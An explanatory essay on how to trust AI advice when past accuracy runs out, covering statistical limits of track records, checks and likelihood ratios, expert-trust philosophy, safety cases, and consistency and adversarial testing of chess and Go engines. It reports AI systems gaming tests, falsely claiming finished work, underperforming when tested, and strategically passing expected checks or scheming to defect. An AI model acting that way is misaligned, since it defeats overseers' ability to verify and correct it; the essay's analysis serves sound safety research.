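# Grounds for trusting AI advice other than past accuracy

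## Why a record of good advice runs out, and what a check can add

The usual reason to trust an advisor, human or AI, is its track record, meaning the share of its past answers that were right, among those whose truth is now known. This works well for tomorrow's weather, because the correct answer is known independently of the advisor within a day. For other questions, the correct answer is known too late to help, or never, so anyone who wants to use the advice needs other grounds for trust. These could include whether the advisor's answers are free of contradictions, how good its reasons and sources are, signs of honesty in its internal computations, whether other models agree, and any part of the advice that a person can verify directly.

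Suppose a government is deciding whether to suppress malaria by releasing mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. Nobody could recall the mosquitoes after their release. An AI system has analysed the ecological data and recommends going ahead. It has previously answered 300 questions on public health and ecology, all correctly. How much should that record count in favour of following its recommendation?

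### What 300 correct answers establish

If an advisor fails at rate p, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely, so after 300 answers without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper 95% limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and calculates that a 1% limit requires exactly 299 clean trials and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. By the same formula, a 10% limit requires only 29. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many answers.

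Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule puts an upper limit on the risk but does not show that the drug is free of the effect. In the mosquito case, even that limit is doubtful, because the rule assumes that the 300 answers were independent and that the new question comes from the same pool.

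A malaria policy can look right after two years and wrong after twenty, so a list of answers with known outcomes leaves out the questions that take longest to settle, which are the ones most like a decision about a gene drive. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 framework for people who pool drug trials, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. Both questions apply to an advisor's record. The government also can't act first and learn from the result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in judging whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Science usually corrects its errors by repeated trial, but here the trial that exposes the error may itself be catastrophic.

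Comparable cases are also scarce. If only ten of the 300 answers concerned irreversible interventions in nature, and all ten were right, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of question is 26%. With five out of five, it is 45%. (These figures come from the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is small.) The other 290 answers may also carry less information than their number suggests, because questions come in families, and an advisor that gets one question in a family right will tend to get the rest right too. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1 within each, 300 answers carry roughly as much information as 158 independent ones.

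The new question may also be of a different kind from the old ones. An advisor that is wrong about one small region of questions and right about everything else can have a clean record if it was hardly ever asked about that region. If the mosquito decision lies inside it, the advice will be wrong despite the 300,000 correct answers. Kaur concludes that a clean test places no limit on failures in real use without a linking assumption, some reason to believe that success on the old questions carries over to the new one. Sometimes there is a decent reason. For example, an advisor that has done well on fifty insect species in thirty countries has probably picked up something general about insects. But confidence in that inference comes from biology and from judgement about the advisor, not from the 95% figure.

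The advisor's behaviour may also change between the record and the decision. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) discusses an AI that carries out six-month tasks safely while planning to defect once it is given the job of creating its own successor. Its record until then is flawless, and another hundred flawless tasks would not improve the evidence. The scenario has some basis in fact, since models can sometimes recognise a test and underperform on purpose. An honest advisor's behaviour may change too, if high-stakes decisions involve longer and harder problems than any in its record.

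Even complete and public records can mislead people who choose among advisors. Philosophers of expertise often treat track records as the best evidence of expertise, and Alvin Goldman lists them among the grounds for trusting one expert over another. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated what happens when scientists rely on them. The simulated scientists estimated the bias of a coin, tossed it once a round, and could see exactly how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. In one version, they formed their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other, they also averaged in the opinions of the colleagues with the best records. This second community was less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it converged too early on the opinions of a few individuals. The result concerns advisors who learn from each other; for a single AI system, gaps in the record matter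 more.

### How a pass becomes evidence

A check is any test of advice that somebody can run before the ground truth is known. The government might ask the advisor the mosquito question in several forms and look for contradictions, or trace every study the advisor cites. Passing a check is evidence that the advice is good only to the extent that bad advice would have failed. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the rate at which good advice passes by the rate at which bad advice passes.

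Suppose the government is 80% confident that the recommendation is good, and that good advice passes the check 95% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time. Among 1,000 such recommendations, 800 are good, of which 760 pass, and 200 are bad, of which 80 pass. So 760 of the 840 passes are good, and a pass raises confidence from 80% to about 90%. Equivalently, multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, gives 9.5 to 1. The 80 bad recommendations that pass are false acceptances, and a check is worth having mainly because it reduces their number. A failed check would change the government's confidence more, lowering it to 25%, because only 40 of the 160 failures are good advice.

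Now suppose the bad advice comes from a strategic advisor, one that aims at something other than the truth and chooses its answers to pass the checks it expects. If its bad advice also passes 95% of the time, then 190 of the 200 bad recommendations pass, and 760 of the 950 recommendations that pass are good. Confidence after a pass stays at 0.80 because good and bad advice are equally likely to pass, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

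Whether 0.90 is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Kaur derives a rule for deploying AI models that also applies to advice. Under this rule, advice is worth following when the odds that it is good exceed the harm from following bad advice divided by the harm from refusing good advice. If a bad release would do twenty times the harm of a needless delay, the government needs odds of 20 to 1, or a little over 95% confidence, but it has odds of only 9.5 to 1.

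The pass rates of 0.95 and 0.40 are invented for the example. In practice, somebody has to measure them on cases where the answer is known. For safety tests, Kaur asks for a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault, and complains that almost no laboratory reports how often its procedure finds the fault in such a model. So a check needs its own track record, which is easier to build than the advisor's because a hundred recommendations with planted errors are much easier to get than a hundred gene-drive releases. Relying on that record still requires a smaller version of the linking assumption, that the planted errors resemble the real ones and the advisor behaves the same way in both settings.

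A check that sharply separates good from bad can provide as much evidence as a long track record. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test exposes 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A single run that finds nothing then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. The benchmark in this comparison looks for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts in an unsafe model and half as often in an acceptable one. If the test instead flags 90% of both kinds of model, a run that finds nothing provides no evidence of safety.

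### Several checks at once

The government could run a second check. Its likelihood ratio multiplies the first one's, provided that bad advice which slipped past the first check is no likelier than other bad advice to slip past the second (and that good advice passes the two independently as well). How much the proviso matters is easy to work out from the same starting point:

| Checks passed | Bad advice that passes all of them | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.80 |
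|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| Two, independent | 16% | 5.6 | 0.96 |
| Three, independent | 6.4% | 13.4 | 0.98 |
| Two, when 80% of the bad advice that passes one also passes the other | 32% | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Three that always give the same result | 40% | 2.4 | 0.90 |

Two passes take the government over its bar of 20 to 1 if the checks are independent, but not if they overlap, and someone who knows only that the advice passed twice can't tell which is the case. If nobody knows how the checks depend on each other, the share of bad advice that gets past both can only be bounded. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, credits bounds of this kind to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If each check misses 40% of bad advice, between 0% and 40% of it gets past both.

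The more layers of protection there are, the more it matters whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times; if they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai also compare seven AI safety techniques against seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively find that many of the failures are shared, though the comparison is theoretical and doesn't measure correlations. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case closer to advice, in which an AI writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is safe, but all ten rest on the same unexamined theory of how AI systems behave. Each paper can be sound on its own terms, yet together they may provide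 little more evidence than one.

### Mistaken advisors and strategic ones

A mistaken advisor tries to give correct advice but errs where its data or reasoning are weak. Those errors don't depend on which tests are coming, so a decent check catches a fair share of them. A strategic advisor places its errors where there are no checks. In the arithmetic, the two advisors differ only in the rate at which their bad advice passes.

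The chance that bad advice passes review can rise without any dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a model on human approval, the errors that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite developers' figures for models from the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because code is easy to check. The figures show that models sometimes make their work look successful when they can't succeed, but not how often that would get past a reviewer on a question about ecology. There is probably a wide range of cases between the plainly mistaken advisor and the plainly strategic one, in which bad advice has a 0.60 or 0.70 chance of passing even though nobody intended it.

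A truly strategic advisor not only weakens each check but also limits what all of them can achieve together. Take the 1,000 recommendations again, and suppose that 20 of the 200 bad ones are strategic and pass every check as easily as good advice does. Enough independent checks will remove nearly all of the other 180, but they will remove the strategic 20 only at the same rate as good advice. Confidence in a recommendation that passes therefore rises towards 800/820, or about 0.976, but no higher. Those are odds of 40 to 1, so if a bad release would do enough harm to require odds of 100 to 1, no number of such checks would be enough. Kaur uses information theory to reach the same conclusion, that when a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can reveal no more than that policy lets through. Raising the limit requires a check that the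 advisor did not foresee or could not prepare for.

### The debate over AI advisors

Writers on AI advisors disagree about how far anyone can overcome these difficulties. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber makes the hopeful case that advisors with reliable and shared methods for finding the truth would warn governments and the public of existential risks, including a runaway acceleration of AI itself, and would help them coordinate a response. Goldhaber assumes the answers will be good, but concedes that validating them might be too hard. Goldhaber's other worries include flattery of the user and a developer's interest in playing down catastrophic risks. These would make validation even harder, because they produce errors that somebody wants to believe.

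Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, consider a military commander who receives a plan from an AI and cannot follow the reasoning. They argue that an explanation would not settle whether to trust the plan, because a model can give a plausible account that has little to do with how it arrived at the plan. They propose having several independently developed AIs work on the same problem, accepting a plan only if the systems converge, and calling in a human when they diverge. The proposal is based on field artillery, where crews fire only once separately calculated firing data match. The check depends on the systems being independent, because systems that share an error can agree on a wrong answer, just as two crews using the same wrong map can produce matching data.

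In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People can judge the work itself when they have experiments or proofs, but in philosophy or futurism they mostly cannot. The alternative is to study how an AI behaves on tasks people can check and predict how it will behave on the rest. Carlsmith thinks such evidence can be extremely powerful once researchers have dealt with scheming, which is an AI's covert pursuit of its own ends. If they have not, the standard of proof is higher, because a scheming AI may tamper with the evidence about how it generalises.

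Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which considers handing over strategic decisions almost entirely, gives a more guarded estimate. It argues that behavioural tests will probably help developers improve their systems but probably won't give high assurance. The tests would have to cover tasks that people could not have checked, "in a regime we can't afford to run even once", and verifying a project that would take humans years may itself take years. One of the essay's proposals is to deliberately weaken human oversight during training, measure how quickly the AI's work gets worse, and extrapolate to tasks that humans cannot oversee at all. This would replace the linking assumption with something closer to a measurement, although it would still require a large extrapolation. Like Carlsmith's optimism, the plan assumes that someone has ruled out scheming by other means.

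*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects to treating every such decision as a forecasting problem. Some choices change the people who live through them, including the standard by which they judge the result, so there is no correct answer for a better forecast to find. Confident advice can make this uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty about facts. An advisor can be right or wrong about the number of malaria cases ten years after a release, but even a perfect record on such forecasts would not settle whether people will be glad to have permanently altered a wild species.

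## How a layperson can choose between human experts

People had to act on advice they could not check long before AI systems existed. Suppose the minister responsible for the mosquito release consults two ecologists, and one recommends going ahead while the other warns against it. The minister knows too little ecology to tell who is right. Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have evidence that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five possible sources of such evidence, of which only the last depends on past accuracy: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs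 of interest or bias, and track records.

### Goldman's five sources

The minister can rarely judge an ecologist's arguments directly, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But the minister can watch the ecologists debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a likely explanation is that the first knows more. Goldman treats this as evidence of expertise, but not conclusive evidence. Speed and fluency are much weaker evidence, because a witness can be coached in both.

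If nine more ecologists side with the one who favours the release, that might seem to settle the matter. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show that it may add nothing. Let H be the claim that the release is safe, X the ecologist who first endorsed it, and Y a colleague who agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

[P(X endorses H | H) ÷ P(X endorses H | not H)] × [P(Y endorses H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y endorses H | X does, and not H)]

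The first bracket is the worth of X's opinion alone. If X endorses 80% of safe releases and 40% of unsafe ones, the first bracket equals 2. If Y is a disciple who always agrees with X, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the total stays at 2. The total also stays at 2 if Y is a colleague who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement raises the total only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong, the second bracket is 2 and the total rises to 4. Y could achieve this by running separate field trials or by checking X's reasons for flaws that X had missed.

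The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field have very often learned from some of the same people. A small group of experts who worked separately can therefore outweigh a larger group who did not.

Goldman treats appraisals, including degrees and professional accreditation, as another form of agreement. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental, so candidates in a mistaken discipline earn their doctorates partly by mastering its mistakes. The timing of appraisals also matters. When Huang made the simulated scientists work alone for 50 coin tosses before they listened to the colleagues with the best records, the community became much more accurate. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped only modestly.

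Evidence of an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose both groups assessed equally good drugs (which is doubtful, since companies may prefer to fund studies of their better drugs) and the nonprofit verdicts were right. Then 38 drugs in every 100 deserved an unfavourable verdict, and at least 33 of those 38 would not have received one in a company-funded analysis. Such an analysis would therefore be at most 38/33 times as likely to avoid an unfavourable conclusion when the drug didn't deserve one as when it did, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to see, because there is no unbiased group to compare it with.

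Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. A novice can use them because some claims that only experts can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then train and vouch for others. Credentials and agreement among experts can therefore count as evidence without the track record of the expert in question, but in Goldman's account they are stronger evidence when someone earlier in the chain of training and endorsement has one.

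### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these criteria are appropriate and that people use them, but he denies that a novice who doesn't know whom to trust can use them to find out. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A consensus is easy to discover, but climate sceptics dismiss the one on climate change as groupthink, and the novice then has to judge whether scientists defer to each other too much. Some deference is normal and necessary in science. A biologist, for example, relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it. The proper amount of deference varies by subfield, so only insiders can tell when it is excessive.

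A novice who relies on appraisals of experts must still choose between appraisers. Credentials don't settle persistent disputes either, because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the climate sceptics, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. As for interests, the sceptics point out that many climate scientists depend on grants. Levy doesn't think the two sides' interests are equivalent, but he thinks a novice would struggle to show why.

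Track records help with simple repairs. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, though not whether the old ones needed replacing. On harder questions, the experts may disagree about the record itself. Researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality. Some studies found many extra suicides and cancer deaths, while another found that total mortality tends to fall in recessions.

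Levy compares a novice who applies the criteria to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who makes judgements in someone else's field from their own reading of the evidence. If a physicist is unreliable about epidemiology, a layperson will be no more reliable about whether epidemiologists are sufficiently independent of one another. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that outsiders have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that such outsiders also need a refined sense of whom to defer to and how, which a novice is unlikely to have.

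Levy thinks the criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they employ. A climate sceptic extends trust in the same way from other institutions, and may check credentials and funding just as carefully. More checking won't help someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions. Levy would rather change the environment in which people decide whom to trust, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, much as trade associations once helped strangers to trust each other's goods.

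### Which grounds survive

Levy's objection works best against criteria that require a judgement about the field itself. Debating performance is the clearest example, and Grundmann, who is otherwise more hopeful than Levy, gives it no substantial weight in *Experts*. He describes a German television debate from January 2019 on whether nitrogen oxides harm people at concentrations near the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, argued that if they did, regular smokers would die within months. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann answered awkwardly with figures and references to countless studies. Both were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But a viewer who looked them up on Wikipedia could have learned that Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides, that Köhler ran a hospital and had never done such research, and that the great majority of specialists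 agreed with Wichmann.

Looking that up took no knowledge of toxicology. Finding out who paid for a study, or whether two ecologists used the same data set, takes no expertise either. One commenter on *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post about judging experts, suggests checking the claims a layperson can check and using the result to estimate how accurate the expert's other claims are. Such facts don't always settle which expert to trust. When both sides have funding that might bias them, somebody still has to judge which bias is worse, and Levy's objection applies again.

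Grundmann proposes that laypeople accept working scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow the consensus among them. They should withdraw that trust if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that scientists have broken the rules of science, as happened under Lysenko in the Soviet Union. Levy could fairly reply that this proposal also extends trust people already have, in this case trust in science as an institution. The proposal gives the minister a usable method but offers little to someone who already thinks the institution is corrupt. One of Levy's reviewers suggested looking for long lines of training and citation, which real experts have and cranks lack. Levy answered that this test exposes cranks but not sophisticated mimics, who can recruit people with real credentials and blame gatekeeping for gaps in their training and citations.

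Levy's pessimism also depends partly on the cases he chooses. He doubts criteria that novices can apply easily, because "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This is plausible for climate change, where the remaining disputes are the ones that easy checks failed to end, but less so for a first gene-drive release, where nobody has had decades to build rival institutes and award rival prizes. He concedes that reminders to check funding and credentials sometimes help.

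A paid advocate is a strategic advisor, so looking good on Goldman's criteria is little evidence that the advocate can be trusted. An honest expert who is out of date doesn't hide it, so a layperson may be able to tell from their publications. The objection therefore shows that Goldman's criteria are not a general defence against deception, though they still have some value against ordinary error.

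### Trust in computations that nobody can follow

Scientists faced a similar problem with computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could inspect. Durán and Formanek (2018) answer it in *Grounds for trust* with computational reliabilism. They adapt Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes the next good cup more likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. By the same reasoning, researchers may believe a simulation's results without following its steps if they have reasons to think the simulation is reliable.

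Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation, which test whether the program correctly solves the underlying mathematical model and whether that model matches the world. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result. The other two are the history of similar methods, including their failures, and the knowledge of the experts who build and judge the simulation. In their main example of robustness, researchers simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy in two ways, one following individuals and the other following whole populations linked by travel. Both models put the peak of the epidemic at nearly the same time, although the population model had 5 to 10% more people infected. But because the researchers had given both models the same starting conditions, the agreement could not have exposed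 a mistake in those conditions.

An AI advisor fits this scheme only in part. Verification needs a mathematical model to compare the program with, and nobody has written one for giving sound advice on malaria. Validation needs observations, which are missing in the cases at issue. Durán and Formanek discuss a comparable shortage in climate science, where they say expert knowledge has to play a larger role, though by their own account it is usually a weak source of reliability. They also cannot say where the chain of reliable processes that support other reliable processes ends, and they offer no measure of how much reliability each source provides. Simulations have one advantage over AI advisors, since an epidemic model doesn't adjust its output in response to an upcoming test.

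### Deference to AI advisors as a safety argument

The most direct proposal to treat AI systems as experts concerns the safety of other AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the safety case, a report in which a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four kinds. Developers can argue that an AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy. For very powerful systems, they might have to argue that credible AI advisors judge the system safe.

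Such deference requires the advisors to be at least as competent as the human decision-makers and to consistently give their best judgement. Clymer and colleagues think competence should be easy to verify by watching the advisors work. They offer two ways to check honesty. One is to compare what an advisor says with what it internally represents as true, although in 2024 nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs. The other is to look for agreement among several advisors and then rule out that they are faking good behaviour, which assumes that advisors who aren't faking would not all be wrong together. Goldman's objection about agreement applies to that assumption, because honest models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

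Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the second route is weakest for work that people can't grade, such as thousands of pages of safety research, which is where deference would be most useful. They propose proceeding in small steps, with trusted AIs helping to develop slightly stronger ones, so that no step goes far beyond what earlier tests covered. Small errors could still accumulate. If each step had a 98% chance of preserving trustworthiness, ten steps would have only about an 82% chance of preserving it. Clymer and colleagues judge that arguments from deference vary considerably in strength.

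In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found it hard to quantify confidence in a safety case arguing that an AI is unable to help with cyberattacks, though trying to do so can improve the argument. Quantifying confidence in an AI's opinion of another AI is unlikely to be easier. Critics quoted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* also warn that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because they are very difficult to write adequately or to review.

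### Where an AI differs from a human expert

Unlike a human expert, an AI can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, so the minister's staff can change one detail and see what happens. For example, they could tell the AI in half the runs that the minister favours the release. If it recommends the release more often in those runs, they have caught it flattering the minister, whereas Goldman's novice could only guess at an ecologist's bias from their funding. The staff don't need to know ecology to see that the answers differ, so Levy's objection only partly applies to this kind of test. The test won't reveal a bias that affects every version of the question equally, and a strategic advisor may recognise it.

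Agreement among copies of an AI is easy to produce and provides little evidence that they are right. A thousand copies that endorse the release are like a thousand disciples repeating their teacher's view. Even models from different companies may depend on one another, and somebody has to measure how much.

Researchers can also look inside an AI. *Evaluating expertise* proposes judging experts who have no track record by the things that should make them accurate, including their data and feedback, their incentives, their thinking power and the time they have spent on the question. A commenter notes that with people, one often has to rely on proxies such as a prestigious university or a nice suit. An AI's developer can measure its training data and computing power, and record its internal activity while it answers. The minister would still depend on specialists to interpret the measurements,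 but those specialists can run the positive controls that Kaur asks for, which gives the minister a better reason to trust them than their reputation.

Fewer people may be able to do such checking if AI takes over the work they used to learn from. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) raises this worry even about spreadsheets, which beginners may have to take on trust because they can't evaluate them.

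An AI also has no career. It has no degree and no standing among colleagues, and a new version with a different character may replace it within months. Its developer does have a reputation, along with a commercial interest in the product. Clymer and colleagues argue that people trust human regulators mainly because of their incentives: regulators answer for bad decisions, and have more to lose than to gain by helping an AI seize power. (Even so, in their survey of thirty people, 17% said they would not report an AI's misbehaviour if it had threatened to make them suffer later.)

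To give an AI something similar, they suggest saving its weights (the numbers set by training) and its memory, so that people can review its advice years later and reward it accordingly. In a related design, the AI cares only about a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.9 by default and drops to 0 if anyone catches it misbehaving. The AI then gains from misbehaving only when the chance of detection is below 10%. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as weak, because it is hard to be confident that an AI has the motives the design assumes. Delay is a further problem for the mosquito release. The review might come twenty years after the advice, and it would influence the advisor only if the advisor cared about a reward that distant and expected somebody to deliver it.

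## A superhuman chess engine tested for contradictions

The best chess programs play better than any human, and their track records are easy to compile because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Their individual judgements are much harder to check. If a program rates a position as slightly better for White and a grandmaster disagrees, the grandmaster is probably wrong. A tester who plays worse than the program therefore has difficulty showing that one of its evaluations is mistaken, which Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) describe as the oracle problem.

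One way to test a superhuman chess engine is to look for evaluations that cannot both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this test to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself.

### Finding errors without the right answers

Suppose some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P that a person can verify, and that whenever they do, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent with this rule if

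P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In chess, one possible rule is that if one board is a rotated copy of another, the two positions are equally good. If the model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the violation alone isn't enough to tell which. The gap between the answers puts a lower limit on the error. If a program gives 0.6 to one position and −0.2 to its equivalent, the gap is 0.8, so at least one evaluation must be off by 0.4 or more, whatever the true value is. Answers that obey the rule may still be wrong, as many would be if a program called every position a draw.

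Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, as a way to build new tests from ones that a program has apparently passed. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. But finding relations that hold requires knowledge of the subject.

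### Four tests of Leela

Fluri and colleagues used four such relations. The first is that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value, provided that there are no pawns (which move in only one direction) and neither player can castle. The second is that a position keeps its value if White and Black swap setups and the turn passes to the other player. The third is that if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it. The fourth is that playing the move Leela recommends should hardly change the evaluation, because an evaluation is supposed to assume best play by both sides.

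For three of the tests, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection tests needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones, each with the same four pieces for both players. Before each evaluation, Leela searched 400 nodes, or steps in its exploration of possible continuations, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers turned off nearly all randomness in the program, so chance does not explain the gaps they found.

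| Test | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare. On rotated and reflected boards, they occurred in about 180 of 200,000 positions, or 0.09%. That is probably higher than Leela's rate in normal use, because the positions were artificial and the researchers compared each one with several transformed versions and recorded the largest gap.

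But some of the failures in real positions were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A program can blunder like this once in thousands of positions and still beat every human, since the blunder loses it at most one game. The government in the mosquito example makes only one decision, so it can't make up for a blunder with later successes.

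### Does more computation remove the contradictions?

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move test with eight times as much search, or 3,200 nodes. The share of positions with gaps above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share with gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. If that trend continued, making them ten times rarer would take between 13 and 80 times as much search.

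Equally strong programs can also differ greatly in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted Stockfish, another superhuman program, until it scored about evenly against Leela. Stockfish's evaluations of a position and its colour-swapped version differed by more than 0.1 in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.07% for Leela. The comparison is rough, since Stockfish more readily rates a position as a certain win or loss, which makes the differences between its evaluations larger.

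Méndez and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, for every relation they tried on more than 40,000 positions. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced this result but disputed its importance. The original study had Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, often in random positions or puzzles. Martin and colleagues found far fewer contradictions when they used positions from real games and had Stockfish look 20 half-moves ahead. They also gave it up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and the contradictions stopped beyond some search depth in every one.

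Martin and colleagues traced most of the shallow contradictions to the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which changes when the board is mirrored. Forcing the same order on both boards removed about 95% of the differences in random positions at depth ten. They therefore call the contradictions a feature of the search, not a bug, and advise against a fix that would slow the program down for no real gain.

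That is a good answer for people who maintain Stockfish, but someone who has to act on a single evaluation has more reason to worry, because one of the two evaluations is wrong whatever the cause. At depth 20, Stockfish still found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the mirror image in about 0.4% of positions from online games. But the unexplained cases that Martin and colleagues reviewed by hand tended to be positions in which one side was winning easily anyway. Judging whether an error revealed by a contradiction matters therefore takes knowledge of the subject.

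### Random and directed search

Because random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between these boards, made small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting again with new boards. Among 50,000 positions, 0.09% had a gap above 0.75 between the two evaluations, compared with 0.01% in a random sample of the same size. This is the basis for the paper's figure of up to nine times more failures. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling did, so it was better only at finding serious failures.

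The random sample in this comparison contained no gap above 1.0, so by the rule of three, the rate of such gaps is below about 0.006%, with 95% confidence. One of the three directed runs did find such a gap. The two results are compatible because the limit applies only to positions drawn at random, and even a tiny rate allows many failures. Eight different pieces can stand on a chessboard in about 178 trillion ways (though many are illegal), and 0.006% of that is more than ten billion.

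A directed search can be even more effective if the tester can see inside the model. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model trained to predict whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact given the most weight in the model's internal computations reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

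Researchers have trained programs to search for failures in software that plays the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman program. The opponent was not a strong player, and Gleave told Scientific American that the researchers could beat such opponents fairly easily themselves. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

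Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training, after which KataGo never lost to the original opponent. Training that opponent further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. The other two defences were nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, and a different type of neural network.

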